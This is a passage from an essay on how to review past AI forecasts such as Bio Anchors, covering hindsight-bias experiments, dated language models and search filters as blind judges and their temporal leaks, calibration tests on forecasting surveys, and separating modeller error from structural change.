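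A reviewer of Bio Anchors who searches documents from 2020 for people who expected rapid AI progress will find some, and their predictions will look impressive. To judge how much weight such a prediction deserved at the time, the reviewer also has to collect equally confident predictions that failed, along with arguments from 2020 that making networks larger would stop improving them. It helps to write down the search terms before looking and to ask someone who expected slow progress what evidence is missing.

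### Judging without the ending

Once the record exists, the reviewer can ask judges who don't know what happened to assess it. If a second group gets the same evidence but is also told the outcome, the difference between the two groups' answers shows how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgement.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students about half an hour of recorded testimony on whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Under a common legal test of negligence, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability, so hiring the operator was justified if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Witnesses said the river had reached dangerous levels in five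 of the past 60 years, though never the height of the new bridge.

Among students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, only 24% would have paid for the operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood, and 57% of them found the city liable, despite instructions to judge by the information available when the city made its decision. For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. The warning made no real difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that asking people only to imagine alternatives is too weak, because the experiments that had reduced hindsight bias made people give reasons for the alternatives.

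The groups were small, and a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning hearing does, so the setting may explain some of the difference. Plaum, Visser and colleagues avoided that problem in a larger medical study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024). They sent written cases to 191 Dutch physicians, who were told at random that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The physicians then estimated how likely a bad outcome had been and said whether the care was adequate.

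| Case | Estimated chance of bad outcome: no ending given | Estimated chance: bad ending given | Care rated adequate: no ending given | Care rated adequate: bad ending given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 14.9% | 32.4% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 32.1% | 43.5% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 49.2% | 62.2% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal case, knowing that the appendix had perforated multiplied the apparent odds by about 2.7, or nearly one and a half bits. That is more than the average distortion in Fischhoff's experiments, even though these were professionals judging familiar work. Knowing the outcome changed their judgment of the care even more. A panel that knew about the perforation would have been more likely than not to call the care inadequate, while five out of six physicians who didn't know thought it was fine.

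A fourth case, a headache, showed no significant effect on either question. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that physicians recognised it as unlikely whatever they had heard about how the case ended. If that is right, a well-known base rate may offer some protection against hindsight bias, but few questions about AI progress have one.

Part of the gap could also be reasonable learning from outcomes, which Fischhoff and Beyth allowed for. Courts have to deal with this too, and the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that they do so inconsistently.

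One small experiment found much less hindsight bias. In *Can knowledgeable experts assess costs and outcomes as if they were ignorant?*, Dulsamphan, Juntama and colleagues (2023) asked 14 clinicians in Thailand to work through three real cases of childhood epilepsy. Some saw the results of a genetic test first and had to act as though they hadn't. The groups did not differ significantly in their estimated costs or predicted patient outcomes. Their diagnostic accuracy differed only in the case hardest to diagnose without the test. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and Dulsamphan and colleagues still recommend blinding.

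Blinded judges can still give biased probabilities if the person who chose their documents knew the outcome. If a reviewer who knows about the attack on Pearl Harbor includes the Honolulu message but leaves out the reports about other ports, a judge who has never heard of Pearl Harbor will still predict an attack there.

AI forecasts are also hard to review because anyone competent to assess a 2020 forecast knows what AI has done since. Reviewers can reduce this problem a little by asking about inputs instead of headline results. Many economists know that AI advanced quickly but not what happened to the price of computation, so they could judge the old price data more or less blind. For the main question, though, reviewers would still need a judge who doesn't know how AI has progressed since 2020.

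### Language models as blind judges

A language model learns from text with a cutoff date, so it could in principle be that judge. The easy way to try this is to tell a current model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the rest had resolved after every cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

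If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, closing 33%. Li and colleagues think that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. That would make it harder to use a current model to reconstruct what could have been known about AI progress, which is also heavily covered.

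To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. So the advantage depended on the training data rather than the difficulty of the questions.

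Models trained specifically for reasoning had larger gaps than the other models, but 98.8% of their explanations contained no later information, so reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so one already stops at about the time of Bio Anchors. It has only 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports dated models of up to 4 billion parameters whose language comprehension approaches that of LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from 2023. Economists use models like these to extract signals from financial news, but it is doubtful that one could follow an argument about effective horizons and brain computation.

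Other groups have used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one about half that size, TypewriterLM, on books and records from 1700 to 1913. These models lack knowledge of later events, as a reviewer wants, but they are weak. TypewriterLM scores below GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model a fifth of its size, on one of two grade-school science tests and about the same on the other.

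*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its dated models as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. Because small dated models are weak, a 2% probability from one is little evidence about what a skilled person could have foreseen. A 40% probability is some evidence that the old text pointed to the development, but only if the same model gives low probabilities to comparable developments that never happened, since a model might give 40% to everything.

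### How later information gets in

A model meant to be trained only on text from before a cutoff date may still have been trained on later text. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but their model still learned some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks in TypewriterLM, including one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date periodicals. If a journal began in 1890, a catalogue may give that date for every volume, including those printed in the 1960s.

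Later influence can also enter when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to rate and improve their model's answers, and this training caused an earlier version to produce listicles. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such influence by drawing the training answers from old documents and rejecting any answer with words that were not in the source passage, except for a short list of function words.

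For commercial models, the stated cutoff is only a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. It then correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November, though they concede that it might have guessed. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, because a model that isn't changed after release cannot contain later information.

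A judge that can search the web has many more ways to learn the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date by searching for evidence on 393 resolved forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's rates were higher, at 81% and 55%. On 93 questions where a page revealed the answer, a model that read only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than predicting 50% every time. Its score improved to 0.108 when it read pages that leaked heavily.

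Some of the leaks would fool a careful human reader as well. One page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A 2016 article on North Korea contained no later information except a December 2023 headline in its "related articles" box. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and showed no war. Leaks are also more common with older cutoffs. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025, so a search for what people knew in 2020 is likely to have a leak rate near the higher figure.

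Filtering search results helps but may not be enough. *OracleProto* (2026), a system for testing forecasting models on past events, still had leaks in 137 of 10,000 sampled search results (1.37%) after filtering. If leaks are scattered at random, a judge who reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one.

Search rankings can also leak later knowledge, even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up before the pandemic. They suggest using simple word matching or an older search model. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) similarly argues that the software that picks out passages for a model to read needs a cutoff date, or it will favour passages that only became important later.

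The choice of questions can itself reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A judge who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and that the question has been resolved can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They also judged over 90% of the questions in one dataset, which researchers had generated from later news reports, to be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

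Reviews of AI forecasts can have the same problem. If a reviewer asks a judge only whether algorithmic progress might turn out faster than Cotra assumed, the judge can guess which input was wrong and in which direction. It would be fairer to ask about prices, spending and the computation required as well, and to ask for a full range for each instead of the chance of a surprise in one direction.

### Testing for leaks

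The standard test of a dated model measures the probability it assigns to descriptions of later events. The lower the probability, the more bits of surprise, as in the log score. Researchers divide the surprise by the length of the text so that long and short descriptions are comparable. Levine and colleagues ran this test on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM around its own cutoff, while a modern model's surprise stayed flat across the centuries.

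A model's surprise can rise overall even if some later facts have leaked into its training data, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain particular events and say when they happened. Under strict grading, TypewriterLM's best version did this for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of events after it. The second figure is only partly reassuring, because a model that recalls so little of its intended training data would rarely reveal leaked facts either. Levine and colleagues' model got 34.5% of earlier events right and 0.0% of later ones, but its developers know that it has picked up facts about the 1940s, so the test must miss some leaks.

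Another method is to withhold the evidence and check whether the model can still answer. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests what a model recalls about a company on a given day by providing only the company's name and the date. If the model can give the direction of the share price without any news to reason from, the answer probably comes from its training data. A reviewer could test for recall of AI progress in the same way, by naming a benchmark and a year and asking for the top score.

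Tests of whether a model remembers later events can also be inconclusive. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), from November, compared versions of a small model with different training cutoffs to measure how much of its skill at economic forecasting came from memory. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the model remembered anything. Memory might also affect what a judge chooses to investigate before it affects any answer. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) examines whether models that remember companies' later revenues investigate different things, even when they can open only documents available at the time. Both models in the study recalled later revenues. Human reviewers searching an archive of old papers have the same problem, because they know the outcome and therefore where to look first.

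### What forecasters can save in advance

Most of this reconstruction would be unnecessary if forecasters kept better records. A basic record would be a dated copy of the forecast in its exact wording, with probabilities for the main event and a range for each input. For Bio Anchors, that would include a range for the speed of algorithmic progress, so that a reviewer could check whether the actual speed fell outside what Cotra thought plausible.

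Forecasters should also record their reasons and the evidence they considered and set aside. A reviewer who finds an old paper predicting fast progress will want to know whether the forecaster missed it or read it and disagreed. Forecasters should note when they relied on private information, so that later readers don't assume everyone had it.

Forecasters can also write down which observations would change their minds, and by how much. For example, a forecaster might write that they will move their median from 2050 to 2040 if the computation needed for a given performance halves every year until 2023. "I would reconsider if progress were surprisingly fast" is too vague to hold anyone to. Better still, forecasters can record how likely each observation is if their own view is right and if the rival view is right. A reviewer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far the forecaster should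 have moved, without relying on anyone's memory.

Web pages change, so saved copies are more reliable than links. El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web, and an individual forecaster can at least save the pages and datasets behind the main numbers. *Hindcast* (2026), a method for testing models on old prediction-market questions, uses monthly archives of Reddit because nobody can alter them after capture. It also compares each model's forecast with the market price at the same moment. A forecaster could keep a similar comparison by recording the current market price or by asking a few outsiders for their own probabilities before the outcome is known, since a later reviewer can no longer find judges who don't know it.

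Keeping a copy of a strong language model released around the forecast date, if its weights can be downloaded, would also help later reviewers. Reviewers of Bio Anchors have to rely on small models that researchers built years afterwards. Someone reviewing a 2026 forecast in 2036 could use a far more capable model to assess the saved documents, and its release date would guarantee that its training data included nothing from the years in between.

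## Measuring whether the miss was large enough to need an explanation

Before asking why a forecast failed, a reviewer should check how surprising the outcome was by the forecaster's own figures. Some misses are too ordinary to need an explanation. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth every time over a long run, the ranges are too wide.

### Finding the outcome's percentile

An outcome's percentile is the share of probability that the forecaster placed below that outcome. In one example, the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answer was $16 billion and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

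An error of nearly a factor of two sounds bad, but its size alone doesn't tell us whether it was surprising. Suppose one respondent had a median of $16 billion and a 90% range from $8 billion to $32 billion. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, a lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice. This means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so half the median and twice the median are equally far from the centre. A 90% range on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which gives the standard deviation (σ) and the outcome's distance from the median in standard deviations (z):

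σ = ln(32/16) / 1.645 = 0.42

z = ln(30.4/16) / σ = 1.52

Revenue came in at about the 94th percentile of the respondent's forecast, so the respondent gave a 6% chance to revenue this high or higher. If a reviewer would have been just as curious about revenue equally far below the median, they should count both ends of the distribution, which raises the probability to 13%.

With other ranges around the same median, the same outcome looks very different:

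| 90% range | Distance from median (standard deviations) | Chance given to $30.4 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| $10.7 billion to $24 billion | 2.60 | 0.5% |
| $8 billion to $32 billion | 1.52 | 6% |
| $4 billion to $64 billion | 0.76 | 22% |

The first forecaster's miss needs some explanation and the third's needs very little, although their medians were equally wrong. On the same scale, a 2030 arrival of transformative AI would fall at about the 8th percentile of the Bio Anchors forecast.

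### How many misses to expect

When a forecaster has given several ranges, a reviewer can also run a coverage test, which compares the share of ranges that contained the truth with the share the forecaster claimed. Someone with twenty sound 90% ranges should expect two misses. If the questions are independent, the chance of no misses is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the chance of five or more is about 4%. A model with six independent inputs, each with a sound 90% range, has a 47% chance that at least one will fall outside its range, so finding one such miss doesn't by itself show that the model was unsound.

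Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, because one development can make many of them wrong at once. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that progress runs fast, and each range has a 35% chance of missing if it does and just under 4% if it doesn't. Each range still misses 10% of the time overall. But the chance of five or more misses in twenty rises from 4% if misses were independent to about 18%, because most misses happen when progress is fast. Five misses would still be a reason to investigate, but they might have a single cause rather than being five separate mistakes.

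Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed AI forecasts it had commissioned from the forecasting website Metaculus and found some of the biggest surprises in questions about computation. Two of these questions were about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy, one for June 2021 and the other for January 2022. Both results fell below nearly all of the forecast distribution, probably because of the same rise in chip prices after the pandemic. Counting them as two separate failures would make the forecasters look worse than they were.

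The AI Digest survey allows a coverage test on more recent forecasts. It had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and some gave optional 80% ranges.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
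| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% claimed. Coverage was much lower on revenue, where more than two in five ranges missed. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed, so some people must have been confident in a number far from the result.

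The survey collected about 900 ranges but covered only seven outcomes. All 111 people who gave a usable range for revenue were forecasting the same year of unusually fast growth, so their 47 misses are closer to one surprise than to 47 separate ones. The survey is therefore better evidence of how wide people's ranges were on these questions than of how well calibrated AI forecasters are in general.

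### What the 2022 tournament asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a useful test because it recorded probabilities from both superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, says participants also had to give detailed reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The organisers offered further prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts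 for dates as far off as 2100 can't be checked in time to award such prizes, so the organisers rewarded longer-range forecasts by reciprocal scoring, in which people do well if they correctly predict what the other participants will say.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Many experts also dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters, according to a reader's comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Hadshar lists only five AI experts for one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI, so an "expert median" can depend on very few people.

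By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on each of four AI tests. The last column of the table below converts the gap between the groups into bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
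| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The benchmark figures make most sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, because the chance of any exact score would be tiny. On that reading, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'.

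### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 0.003% (one in 32,000), under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 0.2% under the experts'. The experts' figure is about 65 times as large, which would put them ahead by six bits.

The one-in-32,000 figure is wrong even if the four questions are independent, because multiplying tail probabilities always gives a small number. A perfect set of medians, with every outcome at the 50th percentile, would give 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and nobody would call that a miss. What matters is how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as this one. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out a method for this. If q is the product of four independent tail probabilities and L is −ln(q), then the answer is:

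q × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6)

This gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. So the superforecasters' miss probably needs an explanation, while sound forecasters fairly often get a result like the experts'.

The questions were not independent either. A better language model can raise the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and skill at competition mathematics helps with both MATH and the Olympiad. Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks move together because they reflect a common capability. A superforecaster who misjudged how fast that capability would grow could miss all four questions because of that one mistake.

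If the four outcomes are instead as tightly linked as possible, the least likely one never happens without the other three. The probability of all four is then the probability of Olympiad gold, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The gap shrinks from six bits to 1.9. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and two or three bits seems more sensible than six. That still favours the experts, but by about four or eight to one instead of 65 to one.

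*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar miss in an earlier experiment. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, and the result on the MATH benchmark fell in the far right tail of their distributions. This makes it less likely that the tournament's participants were just an unlucky group. But much of the same improvement in language models contributed to both sets of results, so they shouldn't count as two separate surprises.

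### The Olympiad figure

The Olympiad question contributes the most to the gap between the groups, but the superforecasters' 2.3% on that question is also their least reliable number. The institute's chart shows that participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold. The 2.3% therefore depends on how those years were converted into a probability for July 2025, and the institute's summary doesn't include the method.

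Hadshar's figures show that participants gave only their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles on another of the tournament's date questions. If the Olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% is below the lowest percentile that anyone stated, so it depends, possibly heavily, on how the analysts filled in the tail of the distribution.

Suppose a forecaster in October 2022 put the 5th percentile five years away and the median 13 years away. Gold came after two and three-quarter years. A bell curve through the two stated points gives a 1.8% chance of gold by then. A lognormal curve through the same points gives 0.4%, and spreading the first 5% evenly over the first five years gives 2.8%. The highest of these is about seven times the lowest, a difference of nearly three bits, although all three use the same answers from the forecaster. That difference is larger than the gap between the superforecasters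 and the experts on the question. If the analysts used the same method for both groups, the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either group's figure, though it would still depend on the method.

Without the Olympiad question, the experts' lead falls from 6.0 to 4.1 bits if the other three questions are independent, and from 1.9 to 1.6 bits if they are as tightly linked as possible.

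An outcome at 2.3% is also less surprising when it is one of many. Across 38 independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about a 59% chance of seeing at least one result that far into a given tail. It would be a mistake to pick out the Olympiad after the fact and treat it as the only question in the tournament.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

The two groups did about equally well in the tournament as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute found a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

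Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions favoured the rules somewhat, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A reviewer should still check how a simple trend line would have done before crediting or blaming anyone's judgement.

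Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, so even the lower forecast was about 30 times the actual amount.

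The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Plausibly, they lean towards the status quo, which makes forecasts more accurate in slow-moving fields and less accurate in fast-moving ones. If so, the experts' lead on AI could reflect general optimism about technology as much as insight into language models. The equal overall scores fit this explanation, but two subjects are too few to establish it.

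The direction of error can also vary within AI. Open Philanthropy tested 69 resolved Metaculus questions by finding each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. For an unbiased forecaster, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The percentiles for all the questions together were spread evenly because two errors cancelled out. Benchmark progress had been faster than forecast, while computation and the number of research papers had grown more slowly than forecast. Some of the slower measures were poor guides to AI progress, such as the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Even so, pooling different kinds of question can hide a bias in each.

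In the AI Digest survey, people underestimated company revenue and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. The forecasts that were too low also had different causes. On Cybench, some respondents judged the tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. On revenue, many extrapolated but assumed it would double or triple in a year. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling an up-to-date starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. A general rule such as "forecasters are too slow on AI" would have improved the revenue and Cybench forecasts but made the SWE-Bench forecast worse.

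### Misses that resist scoring

Some of the most important misses have no percentile because the forecast gave a single figure instead of a distribution. These include any misses in the growth rates that Bio Anchors held fixed. Cotra obviously didn't mean those rates to be taken literally, since that would put all the probability on one value and give nearly any other result a log score of minus infinity.

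A reviewer can still measure the size of such an error and its effect on the model. If a model assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, but the true rate was once a year, then over five years it would predict a fourfold gain when the real gain was 32-fold, an error of a factor of eight. Whether that was surprising depends on a range that nobody stated. The reviewer could base one on how wrong earlier estimates of similar rates had been, or ask someone who doesn't know the outcome, but it would be the reviewer's range, not Cotra's. The revenue example shows how much freedom that gives the reviewer, since moving from a wide range to a narrow one turned an ordinary error into a one-in-200 event.

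Vague questions are also hard to score, because readers can disagree about whether a forecast such as "Advanced AI will exist by 2030" came true. The tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but it is partly a forecast of Bostrom's opinions. Even a clear question can become unanswerable. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, and the company then dropped that category from its framework.

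Small differences in wording can also decide whether there was a miss. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) looks like the tournament's Olympiad question, but a proprietary system doesn't count. Traders in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about a clause requiring the AI to have been built before the contest. One wanted to settle the market if a new model scored gold on the previous year's problems, and another thought the clause plainly ruled that out.

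Sometimes people agree on the question but not on the measurement. The FrontierMath forecasts started from OpenAI's own measurement of about 25%, but Epoch AI measured the final result. The best score Epoch AI had measured for the same model was 18.7%. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks during 2025, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Epoch AI also revised the year-end OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

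In cases like these, the reviewer can find the outcome's percentile under each measurement and see whether the verdict changes. The median OSWorld forecast was 60%, so progress was faster than expected by either figure. But if a respondent's 80% range ended at 70%, only the first figure fell within it.

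## Separating modeller error from structural change

When a miss is large enough to need an explanation, the reviewer has to determine whether the forecaster misjudged something that was already true or the world changed afterwards. Both can leave the same pattern of errors. Economists have studied this problem for decades because their models often forecast well for years and then fail badly in a recession.

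### Why forecasts fail

Michael Clements and David Hendry developed the standard account of how economic forecasts fail. A forecaster can estimate a quantity badly, use a wrong or incomplete model, or face a shift in the economy itself. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that such shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, which they define as a forecast doing significantly worse than expected.

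A bad model is a lesser problem than a structural change, because a model that leaves out something important will have made large errors in the past too, and anyone who checked its record would expect more of them. A structural change makes that record misleading. In 1947 the economist Lawrence Klein asked whether anyone would forecast wartime employment by putting numbers into equations that described peacetime behaviour. During the recession of 2008–2012, forecasts of British output failed while unemployment stayed easy to forecast, which suggested that the relationship between the two had changed.

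A little algebra shows why a shift does so much damage. Let y be the yearly growth of some quantity, measured in doublings:

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

Here θ is average growth, z is an outside influence, κ is its average value, β is how strongly z affects growth, and ε is random noise that averages zero. A forecaster who doesn't know about z will predict θ every year. The errors will be larger than necessary, but they will average zero because z − κ averages zero.

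Now suppose average growth changes from θ to θ*. The forecaster's average error becomes

θ* − θ

and it stays there, year after year and in the same direction, until the forecaster revises the estimate. Knowing about z doesn't help. Even a forecaster who had exactly the right equation before the shift makes this error. A change in β alone would make the errors larger without pushing them to one side.

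These yearly errors compound in a forecast of a level many years ahead. If growth rises from one doubling a year to two, the forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and about 1,000 after ten.

This account assumes that the forecaster estimated θ from a long run of data and got it about right for the past. Cotra set the growth rates in Bio Anchors partly by judgement, so they could have been wrong from the start. If θ̂ is the forecaster's estimate, the average error splits into two parts:

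θ* − θ̂ = (θ* − θ) + (θ − θ̂)

The first bracket is structural change and the second is misestimation, which counts as modeller error if the forecaster could have avoided it. A reviewer can observe only their sum from what happens after the forecast. To separate them, the reviewer has to know θ, the quantity's actual growth rate before the forecast.

Castle and colleagues point out that a wrong starting figure can also look like a shift. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of computation per dollar were already wrong soon after participants made them. Participants quoted by Hadshar attributed the errors to bad data, though the errors could have been mistaken for the effect of a sudden jump in chip performance. On one team, five of the eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and many forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

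Forecasters usually can't avoid the first error after a shift, but they can avoid repeating it. One method is to forecast from the latest observed growth instead of the old average. In the example above, a forecaster using this method would be wrong in the first year and then right on average, though the forecasts would be noisier because each would depend on a single year. A forecaster who makes a long run of errors in the same direction should therefore have adjusted, whatever caused the first one. Cotra did adjust, moving her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

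### Putting the real inputs into the old model

A reviewer can narrow down the cause of a miss by replacing the forecaster's inputs with the values that occurred and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the new forecast is right, the error was probably in the inputs rather than the model's structure. If it is still wrong, the model probably left something out or the relationships it relied on changed.

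John Crox assembled the figures for such a test in 2025, when he was checking a 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Davidson's model built on Bio Anchors and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox compared the growth rates in both forecasts with measurements by the research group Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison in his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten. The figures are yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

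| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Length of training run | Omitted | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute (product of the above) | 2.4 | 10.7 | 100% |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but this appears to be a slip. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.4 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3), and Crox puts Davidson's original rate at about 2.5. The 3.6 is Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation alone (1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5). Because growth compounds, a forecast of 3.6 would be too low by a factor of about 54,000 after ten years, and a forecast of 2.4 by about 3.6 million.

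A hand calculation shows how much the inputs matter to the date. Take the medium-horizon anchor, which needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. On Cotra's assumptions, a billion dollars in 2025 buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms are four times better than in 2020, for an effective total of 1.6 × 10²⁷. That leaves a factor of about 19 million to make up, and the time it takes is

years = ln(19 million) / ln(yearly multiple)

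This gives 19 years, or 2044, with Cotra's 2.4, and seven years, or 2032, with Epoch's 10.7, so replacing the growth rates brings the date forward by twelve years. Neither date is the model's actual output, because the calculation ignores the model's ceilings and uses a single anchor.

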